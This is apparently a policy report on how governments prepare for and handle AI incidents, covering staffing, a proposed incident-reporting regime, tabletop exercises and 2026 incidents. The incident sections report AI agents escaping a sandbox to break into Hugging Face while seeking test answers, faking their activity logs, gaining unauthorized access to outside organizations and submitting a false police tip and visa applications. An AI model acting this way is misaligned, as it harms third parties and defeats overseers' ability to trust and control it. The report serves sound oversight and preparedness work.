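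The Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) serves 65 executive branch agencies, and the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) found in 2025 that some of them were frustrated with VITA's registry of AI uses, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia's artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025). A bill in the 2026 session would have added to VITA's work by having it sort AI uses by risk, update the registry and support a new AI safety council. Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) shows that VITA asked for $300,000 to hire two people for this, or one for every 32 or 33 agencies. Ten days after JLARC's 2026 review, Governor Spanberger gave state officials more work through Executive Directive 6, which specifies no spending amount.

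JLARC also looked at the office that drafts the state's bills. The office has "limited technology law expertise," which could make it harder to advise legislators on AI, according to WVTF's *Delegate* (2026). JLARC staff suggested that hiring outside lawyers might be cheaper than employing specialists. The problem is pressing because lawmakers have already decided to regulate AI in 2027, according to Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs the legislature's joint technology committee. A badly drafted definition could exclude an incident from the law, as California's high threshold for reportable harm already does.

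New York's experience shows how little an audit can change. In April 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited four agencies and found that the state's AI policy did not give them enough guidance to meet the policy's expectations. *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026) describes how, a year later, the state expanded an AI assistant from a 1,200-user pilot to its whole workforce of more than 100,000. The state calls the tool a secure environment, but its public announcements did not link to any explanation of what limits apply to the data employees type into it. New York may have fixed the problems privately, and the comptroller could find out with a follow-up audit of how employees use the assistant.

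### Why specialists are hard to hire

Federal agencies have trouble finding people who understand AI, even just to buy it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined 13 purchases at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. Some officials struggled to get data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and some found the costs hard to understand. An agency in that position has to rely heavily on what the seller tells it. The four agencies also did not regularly record what they had learned, so one office could repeat another's mistakes. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start recording these lessons.

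Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more at private companies. The work may also require a security clearance, which many outside evaluators lack and which takes time to get. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, recommends higher salaries for technical staff, faster hiring and clearances, and wider use of special hiring powers.

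CAISI has recruited from AI companies, and Kratsios wants to attract more people for "tours of duty," which are limited periods of government work. These might appeal to researchers who would leave a private career for two years but not permanently. But if a recruit waited six months of that time for a security clearance, CAISI would get only 18 months of full work before losing someone who knew how its tests worked. Recruits who expect to return to a company may also find it awkward to criticize that company's model. CAISI could reduce this problem by not assigning them to their former employers' models, although this is harder with few staff.

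Burns's removal probably made recruitment harder. Few companies train frontier models, so many of the best candidates have worked at one of them. If the White House might dismiss new directors within days, partly because of where they used to work, a higher salary will not fully make up for the risk of leaving a secure job.

Vaintrob also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government in a crisis. This would cost less than employing them all year, and agencies could complete the clearances and conflict-of-interest checks in advance. But the companies might need the same experts during the emergency.

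### Should governments adopt AI faster?

Some of the shortage might disappear if AI did more of the work. Vaintrob argues that governments slow to adopt AI will lose the ability to respond to the problems it causes. Companies are adopting AI faster, and old computers, slow purchasing and fear of blame will continue to hold government back. AI may also create new problems faster than officials can handle them with today's methods. Agencies cannot catch up quickly because they must first train staff and change sensitive systems, so a government that waits may end up adopting AI in a rush after a crisis, with little time to test it.

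Part of the argument is that even a constant delay could leave government further behind each year. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and government stays two years behind. Companies' tools will always be four times as capable as the government's, but the absolute difference will double each year. Whether that matters depends on the job. A two-year-old model may be adequate for summarizing letters, but in cybersecurity a delay of months can be serious. For example, a state that tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the network was safe, but GPT-6 Astra would have broken into it.

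The evidence that governments are slow to adopt AI is mixed. Vaintrob cites figures that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, but an agency can also buy AI without hiring anyone to build it. Federal agencies' reported uses of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024. Many states were further behind on controls than on adoption. By late 2024, employees in 82 percent of state technology offices were using generative AI every day, according to NASCIO figures that Sofi cites, while a Pew survey found that only 24 percent of states had rules for the data involved.

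Vaintrob also takes the dangers of hurried adoption seriously. An AI system with access to government records gives attackers another way to reach them. Officials may come to depend on a company they are supposed to oversee. They may also lose a tool without warning, as agencies that relied on Mythos or Fable would have when the federal government took those models offline. Pennsylvania moved more slowly. Before giving employees an AI tool, it negotiated an agreement with a union representing nearly 10,000 of them. The agreement bars the use of AI in disciplinary decisions.

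Vaintrob recommends starting with measures that make adoption both faster and safer, such as hiring technical staff and modernizing data systems. She also wants safeguards that are easy to follow, because agencies will drop burdensome ones in an emergency. For a state, using AI to look for flaws in its own benefits system is a good first step, because staff can confirm each flaw before they change anything. Letting AI reject claims is much riskier, because a mistake could leave a family without income before anyone noticed. In either case, the agency should practice working without its main AI supplier, so that losing the supplier does not stop the service.

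## Crisis scenarios and tabletop exercises

Researchers and governments use hypothetical crises to study what an audit can't show, such as whether officials would know whom to call during an attack. Some researchers design a response based on a scenario. Governments also hold tabletop exercises, in which officials hear about an unfolding crisis and discuss what they would do at each step.

### A proposal for reporting and containing incidents

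In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a law to govern AI incidents from before a model's release until after the damage is over. The proposal draws on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, all fields where one accident or attack could kill thousands of people.

Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case." This is a type of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. It would be supported by narrower claims, for example that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit flaws. The evidence for this narrower claim could be a trial in which such people did no better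 with the model than without it.

After release, the developer would have to tell a government agency about any event that weakens one of these claims, immediately if possible and within 24 hours of discovering it at the latest. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model cannot help amateurs attack essential services, and then found that the model had given someone instructions for attacking an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

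An engineer on night duty can apply this definition more easily than one based on harm. The OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard covers events that "could plausibly lead to" several kinds of serious harm. The engineer may not know enough about water plants to judge that, but can check whether an event contradicts something the company has already written. This definition also covers near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out. Nuclear regulators already collect reports of near misses. In 2024 a plant operator notified them that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger.

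The agency would then coordinate containment, for example by warning the target and giving the police what the developer knows about the attacker. Once the danger had passed, it could demand logs and access to the model to find out why the safeguards had failed. It could also order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Regulators in other industries have made similar changes after accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant after the Three Mile Island accident.

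The design has some gaps. A developer could reduce its reporting duties by making fewer claims, so Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require broad claims. That would take expert staff, whom CAISI already struggles to recruit. Ortega also doesn't specify how much an event must weaken a claim before the developer has to report it. Every successful jailbreak arguably weakens a claim that the safeguards work, and a developer that found 40 a week would file about 2,000 reports a year. The regime applies only to models that are already public, so it would not have covered the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026. Ortega also doesn't settle how it would apply to open-weight models.

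### One incident, hour by hour

Ortega illustrates the regime with a phishing attack on the electricity grid. The developer phones the agency six hours after discovering the attack, and the agency starts looking for the root cause 20 days later. He doesn't name the agency or give the states a role.

The table below adds both to an invented attack on a water utility that serves 300,000 people. A criminal uses a closed model's agents to enter the utility's network, although the model's developer had claimed its safeguards would prevent this. The federal roles follow a draft update of the national cyber response plan, as described by Newsweek and quoted in Snyder's *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5*. The FBI pursues the attacker, CISA helps the victims, and a Cyber Unified Coordination Group coordinates the agencies.

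| Time since discovery | Developer | Federal government | State and utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 0 (Saturday, 2 a.m.) | Confirms the attack, suspends the account and saves its logs | Does not know yet | Do not know yet |
| Hour 1 | Finds the claim that the attack contradicts, so it must report | Does not know yet | Do not know yet |
| Hour 2 | Calls the federal emergency line and names the utility | CISA's duty officer calls the utility and the state, then alerts the FBI | The state's emergency duty officer calls the water regulator and the state's security chief |
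| Hour 4 | Sends the attacker's internet addresses and a list of what the agents did | CISA helps search the network; the FBI starts tracing the attacker | The utility disconnects its pump controls and runs the pumps by hand; the state finds extra operators |
| Hour 8 | Searches other accounts and finds targets in two more states | The coordination group meets; CISA warns both states | The governor's office tells residents what it knows about the water |
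| Hour 24 | Files a written report | Asks other developers to look for the same attack | The health department reviews the first water tests |
| Day 3 | Tests a repair to its safeguards | CISA and the utility confirm that the intruder is gone | The utility reconnects its controls one at a time |
| Day 22 | Gives investigators the full logs and access to the model | Starts looking for the root cause, then orders developers to fix it | The state publishes a review of its own response |

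The result depends heavily on the call at hour 2. If the developer waited the full 24 hours, an attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra was in the Zero Energy test could finish before anyone outside the company knew. A 24-hour limit is reasonable for reporting to a regulator but too long for warning a victim. A law could give developers an hour or two to warn any target they can identify, and longer to file the report.

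Suspending the account might not remove the attacker, who could already have stolen passwords or left software behind, so the utility keeps running its pumps by hand until the search is finished. It can do this only if it still has manual controls and people who know how to use them.

If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would see the attack. The utility might be the first to notice, perhaps when a pump failed, and it would have to warn the state, which would then warn CISA. States should rehearse this version as well.

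### AI-specific plans or all-hazards plans

Other response designs assume different kinds of AI emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) found that governments and developers had no shared way to recognize a loss of control and no agreed point at which one should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not contain an AI system that had escaped human control, especially if it had taken over computers or other resources before anyone noticed. The report recommends common detection criteria, escalation procedures that developers practice regularly, and research on containment.

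The federal government has a severity scale for cyber incidents, but it is not enough on its own to set a threshold for responding to a loss of control over AI. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek newspaper relaying a Newsweek report, describes six levels, from an unconfirmed or trivial event (white) to an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives (black). Because the scale ranks incidents by their consequences, an AI agent that had copied itself to thousands of servers without yet damaging anything might rate only a level 2, for incidents that could have wider effects. But that might be the best time to stop it. A threshold for loss of control would also need to consider whether the agent is spreading and whether its developer can still shut it down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three severity classes,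 each matched to scenarios, so that the response is proportionate.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) examines how China, which already includes AI in its general emergency system, prepares for AI emergencies. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A separate guide for generative AI, issued in September 2025, has ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific safeguards for each dangerous capability a model might reach, an approach they compare to fire-resistant building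 codes rather than fire escapes.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, also compares AI risk to fire but assumes that some fires will start anyway. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. He proposes something like the civil defense programs of the Cold War, with tasks for everyone from households to the national government. He wants states to keep communications that work if AI fails, build relationships with local companies whose AI systems could affect others, and find out whether they have the legal authority to disconnect a dangerous system. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but a data center may run software for many customers. Unless officials have prepared with its operator,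 they may not be able to work out in time what to shut off.

These designs all depend on detecting trouble early and on deciding beforehand who does what. Somani and colleagues and Jackson also want people to practice. The main disagreement is over how much AI emergencies differ from other emergencies.

Most American emergency managers use all-hazards planning, which prepares for the consequences of a disaster whatever its cause. A hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent caused the outage. Staff also get more practice, because they use the same procedures in every flood, and they can start work before anyone knows who or what caused the disaster. In 2023, FEMA and CISA extended this approach with their first guide to planning for cyber incidents, written for state and local emergency managers. Internationally, Chatham House similarly suggests adapting existing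 arrangements, such as those for financial crises, and adding AI-specific updates.

The case for a separate AI plan is that an AI incident can require work that a storm does not. Jackson points out that repair crews can fix fallen power lines, but an outage caused by AI might keep returning until someone finds and stops the software. But separate plans can lose attention when a new danger appears. The research organization CNA (2026) describes how civil defense agencies merged into emergency management after the Cold War. The field then turned to terrorism after 2001, to large natural disasters after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and to public health during the 2009 flu pandemic.

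A state would probably do best to keep one emergency plan and add a short section on AI. The section would list 24-hour contacts at the main developers and cloud companies, the legal authority for disconnecting a system, and the names of experts who can judge whether a model is under control. Everything else, from shelters to backup power, could stay in the general plan, where staff will use it often.

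### What the exercises found

The best-documented exercises on AI crises come from RAND, which has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and others. The table lists some of RAND's exercises and exercises run by American, Canadian and European governments.

| Exercise | Participants | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA's first AI tabletop, June 2024 | More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies | A security incident in a system that uses AI |
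| Cyber Storm IX, 2024 | State governments, infrastructure operators and foreign partners, among others | An attack through badly configured cloud services, mainly on food and agriculture |
| Robot Insurgency, RAND, 2025 | 50 people in four runs | Uncontrolled AI agents attack vehicles, robots and utilities |
| Canadian scenarios workshop, spring 2025 | Hosted by a think tank and the Privy Council Office | Possible futures for AI and their effects on security |
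| Societal Warfare, RAND, June 2025 to April 2026 | Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers in seven runs | China exploits anger about AI, including over lost jobs |
| Viral Uplift, RAND, published April 2026 | 119 people in ten runs | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
| European exercises, RAND and partners, published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks |

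CISA ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes a four-hour session at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where participants practiced sharing information and coordinating a response. CISA used the exercise to develop a playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. Both the exercise and the playbook predate models that can break into a hardened network unaided.

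*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later. Participants learned that the attackers were AI agents, which had spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

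Participants' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the agents were acting on their own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both at once would be very difficult, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the response in the second. But they found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

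They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how to coordinate quickly with the companies that owned it. These problems came up in all four runs.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, many of whom already knew the arguments about AI risk. RAND's researchers also wrote the scenario and identified the main themes from the notes. The exercise is therefore good evidence that some questions have no ready answer, but a weak guide to what a real group of advisers would decide. It also can't show how likely such an attack is, because the researchers chose loss of control as the subject.

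The European exercises included more serving officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. Officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. To act against the developer, ministers had to admit their own mistake and damage a company they had promoted. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks.

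Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost most of its influence over the situation. The officials had also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold in advance. They found specific advice to the most exposed organizations more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

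Only one of these exercises connects job losses with security. In Societal Warfare, China used online influence campaigns to exploit Americans' anger about lost jobs and AI safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the exercise finds that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The finding is plausible, but it came from people playing federal officials. A governor's staff might have identified different problems, such as a shortage of police or a federal agency that would not share information.

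*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the Viral Uplift exercise gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These systems would also help in a natural outbreak. Participants disagreed more about AI, including whether to restrict models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, ran a one-day workshop with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Participants examined possible futures rather than rehearsing a response. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios. A workshop like this can help a government decide what to plan for. Like the United States, Canada is a federation,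 so it would then need to work out which tasks fall to its provinces and rehearse those tasks with them.

House members and staff also took part in an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The scenario was a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, with suspected Chinese cyberattacks on ports, freight rail and airports. Some of the attacks used AI to steal login details or spread misinformation. Participants struggled to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the companies that ran them, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. Private owners also complicated the response in the Robot Insurgency exercise.

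Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have privately worked through how the public and politicians might react to an AI catastrophe. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months, though OpenAI said it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, partly to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Governments should not assume that it also prepares the companies to help with recovery, such as restoring a state's water supply.

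None of these scenarios required a labor department to pay benefits during a long wave of layoffs. A state could cheaply design one that does. In the first month, new unemployment claims double. In the third month, the trust fund runs out, and officials must arrange a federal loan. In the sixth month, the first workers use up their benefits while Congress is still debating whether AI is the cause. Officials from the labor department, the budget office and the governor's office would have to say what they would do at each point and which law would allow it.

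### What an exercise can test

A tabletop exercise is good for finding gaps in authority and missing contacts. If two officials each think the other can order a utility to disconnect, the facilitator will find out within minutes. The exercise is a poor test of speed, because a participant can say "I would call the utility" in five seconds, but in a real attack the phone number might be wrong, or the only person with the password might be asleep. Participants also have little to lose and know the exercise will be over in a few hours. Oikonomikos Tachydromos cites 2022 CISA guidance warning that the first two days after a cyberattack may bring confusion, communication failures and the loss of digital evidence, conditions that tabletop participants can discuss without having to work in them.

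Organizers can make a tabletop exercise more demanding by setting goals in advance and adding obstacles. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, the security researcher Brian Donohue calls exercises without a clear purpose "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" because they produce no measurable result. Consultants quoted in the article recommend tracking metrics such as response time and adding complications such as a chief information officer stuck in an elevator.

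To measure how fast people respond, a state has to make them do the work. It could call the emergency contacts in its plan on a random night and record how long each takes to answer. One successful call is weak evidence that a contact is reliable, and even a contact who failed to answer 45 percent of the time would answer five calls in a row about one time in 20. Twenty successful calls in a row would be much stronger evidence, because a contact who failed to answer just 14 percent of the time would have about the same chance of answering them all. These calls cost almost nothing, so a state could make them every month. It could run more expensive drills, such as operating a water plant by hand for a day, once a year.

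### After-action reports

An after-action report records what worked and what failed in an exercise or a real event. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) draws its findings from both the planning and the exercise itself. This is useful because organizers may discover while preparing that two agencies have no agreed way to share information.

Publishing these reports lets other governments learn from a failure without repeating it. If one state discovers that it has no authority to disconnect a data center, the other 49 can check their own laws. Legislators and auditors can also use the report a year later to check whether the agency fixed the problem. Without that check, an agency could find the same gap in every annual exercise and still count each exercise as progress.

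Publishing the results of an exercise could help an attacker. It may also make officials less frank, if they expect to read about their mistakes in a newspaper, and might lead an agency to choose an easy scenario. RAND's reports avoid some of these problems by describing the discussion without attributing comments to particular people. A state could publish each gap in general terms, with the office responsible for fixing it and a deadline, and keep the technical details confidential. It could then repeat the part of the exercise that failed. For the water attack scenario, the state might report that it took 70 minutes to reach the utility against a target of 15, that the emergency management office will correct the contact list within 30 days, and that it will test the list again one night without notice.

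## How governments handled the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 officials also had to deal with real AI incidents. Governments usually learned of an incident from a company that no AI law clearly required to report it. The longest known delays were in detecting the incidents, some of which began months before anyone noticed them. Most of the public record comes from companies, police statements, lawsuits and journalists, so it is less complete than a good after-action report.

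The table divides each response into four intervals. "None" means that whoever detected the incident already knew its source.

| Incident | Start to detection | Detection to identifying the source | Identifying the source to telling a government | Notice to containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, June | 4 days or less, counting from launch | None | Unknown | About a day |
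| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July | At most 4.5 days for Hugging Face; about 10 for OpenAI | 7 days | Unknown for OpenAI; Hugging Face told police before it knew the source | Hugging Face acted before giving notice; OpenAI began at least 4 days after it |
| Intrusions into three companies, disclosed July 30 | Unknown | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| False visa applications, May and August | 4 to 5 months for the first | None | Under 3 weeks | Unknown |
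| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | 72 days | None | 9 days | 2 days at most |
| False records requests in Virginia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI-assisted attacks, autumn | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Continuing in December |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | Does not apply | Does not apply | Unknown | Years of work for some networks |

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

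The federal government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, four days after Fable went on sale. American and British testers had reviewed Fable before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. A team at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the two spoke the same day. California's SB 53 did not require Amazon to report the flaw, because the law applies to a model's developer.

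Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and a second model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The letter barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to CEPA, the shutdown came less than 24 hours after Amazon's complaint.

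The evidence behind the order is still in dispute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and said it exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders can't judge who was right, because CAISI stopped publishing its assessments that month.

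The legal basis was uncertain too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but barred foreign nationals of every country. The essay also questions whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Users get answers without ever seeing the model's weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

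Other departments had no formal part in the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler said the letter went through no interagency review and did not need one. Skipping the review made the order faster, but it also meant that nobody outside Commerce had to consider whether a narrower remedy would work.

Lifting the order took much longer than imposing it. White House officials at first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the models' safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Commerce let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls completely on June 30. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's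 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked this particular jailbreak. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included detecting and addressing security risks.

Customers lost access to two models for 18 days because of a flaw that one added safeguard could block. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) attributes this to the lack of a standard federal process for judging such risks and of proportionate remedies. One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, saying that the order threatened its existence because its developers were in Canada. Four House members from both parties asked Commerce to explain its legal authority.

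The White House handled OpenAI's next models more gently. Before the GPT-5.6 family came out in late June, officials asked OpenAI to limit access to a small set of vetted American organizations, and the company agreed. This arrangement avoided a sudden shutdown, but it depended on OpenAI's consent and on standards the government had not published.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report, together with Hugging Face's own timeline as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives these dates:

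- May 26: Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting internet access that they should not have had.
- June 27: A security alert led responders to agents misusing internal software during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.
- July 5: Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of that software, and took it offline.
- July 7: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
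- July 9 to 13: Agents broke into Hugging Face, until its security team cut off their access.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- July 19: A new alert reached OpenAI's security staff.
- July 20: OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began containment.
- July 21: OpenAI announced its responsibility.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion first and stopped it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The spokesperson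 gave no date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI took to tell a government.

A shared reporting office might have shortened the seven days it took to identify the source. By July 5, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over internal software, and by July 16, Hugging Face had told the police that an AI agent had attacked it. An official who had received reports of both incidents could have called OpenAI four days before the company linked them itself. But no law clearly required OpenAI to report the takeover.

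Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that even the intrusion may not have triggered a duty to report under the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody was hurt, so only the category for models that deceive their developers could apply. That category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and the event must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

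California, where OpenAI is based and whose law was in force, decided that the intrusion did not qualify. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had let investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This evidence makes deception easier to establish, but it is still doubtful that the intrusion showed a greater risk of catastrophe, because it did limited financial damage and no physical harm.

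Even a report would have given the state little information. Arnold and Llerena note that the laws require little more than the date and a short summary. An official would also need to know how long the developer took to notice the incident, whether earlier warnings had gone unheeded, and whether the danger was over. The outside investigation did not answer all of these questions. OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

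After OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress asked for information and proposed laws. On July 31 the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, concerned that OpenAI seemed to have failed to detect and stop its agents in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two bills from the same weeks. Senator Mark Warner proposed testing models before deployment and creating a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems.

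California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further without using the state's AI law. He opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued on November 16, 118 days after the company's announcement. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A subpoena can compel answers that a brief incident report would not contain, but it is slow. In November, Bonta's office said OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

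Hugging Face's response also exposed a problem that state security teams could face. Its staff first tried using leading commercial AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the agents had done. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. A state could approve and install such a model in advance, which would also keep stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence on its own computers.

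### Incidents that companies found in their own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own past tests. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations it did not name. Lau and colleagues report that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluations, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. A random sample of 1,000 evaluations would have had only about a 2 percent chance of including even one of the incidents. A government that asks a company to look for past incidents should ask what share of its records the company searched.

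Governments could not rely on the victims to warn them either. Some of the organizations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models targeted that summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after Anthropic. None of the three companies' incidents triggered California's reporting law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

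In autumn, Anthropic found that its models had sent false information to governments. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, told the police on October 7, and met with them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

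TRT Haber, a Turkish news channel, reported that Anthropic had concealed the tip for more than two months, but the police account contradicts this. Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only the remaining nine days. To learn of the tip sooner, Anthropic would have needed to check what its agents were submitting during the test. It told the police that it had since ended the test and added another check for future tests.

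The same search turned up false visa applications. A model had submitted one through a State Department website in May and 19 more in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state and local agencies, and notified each agency.

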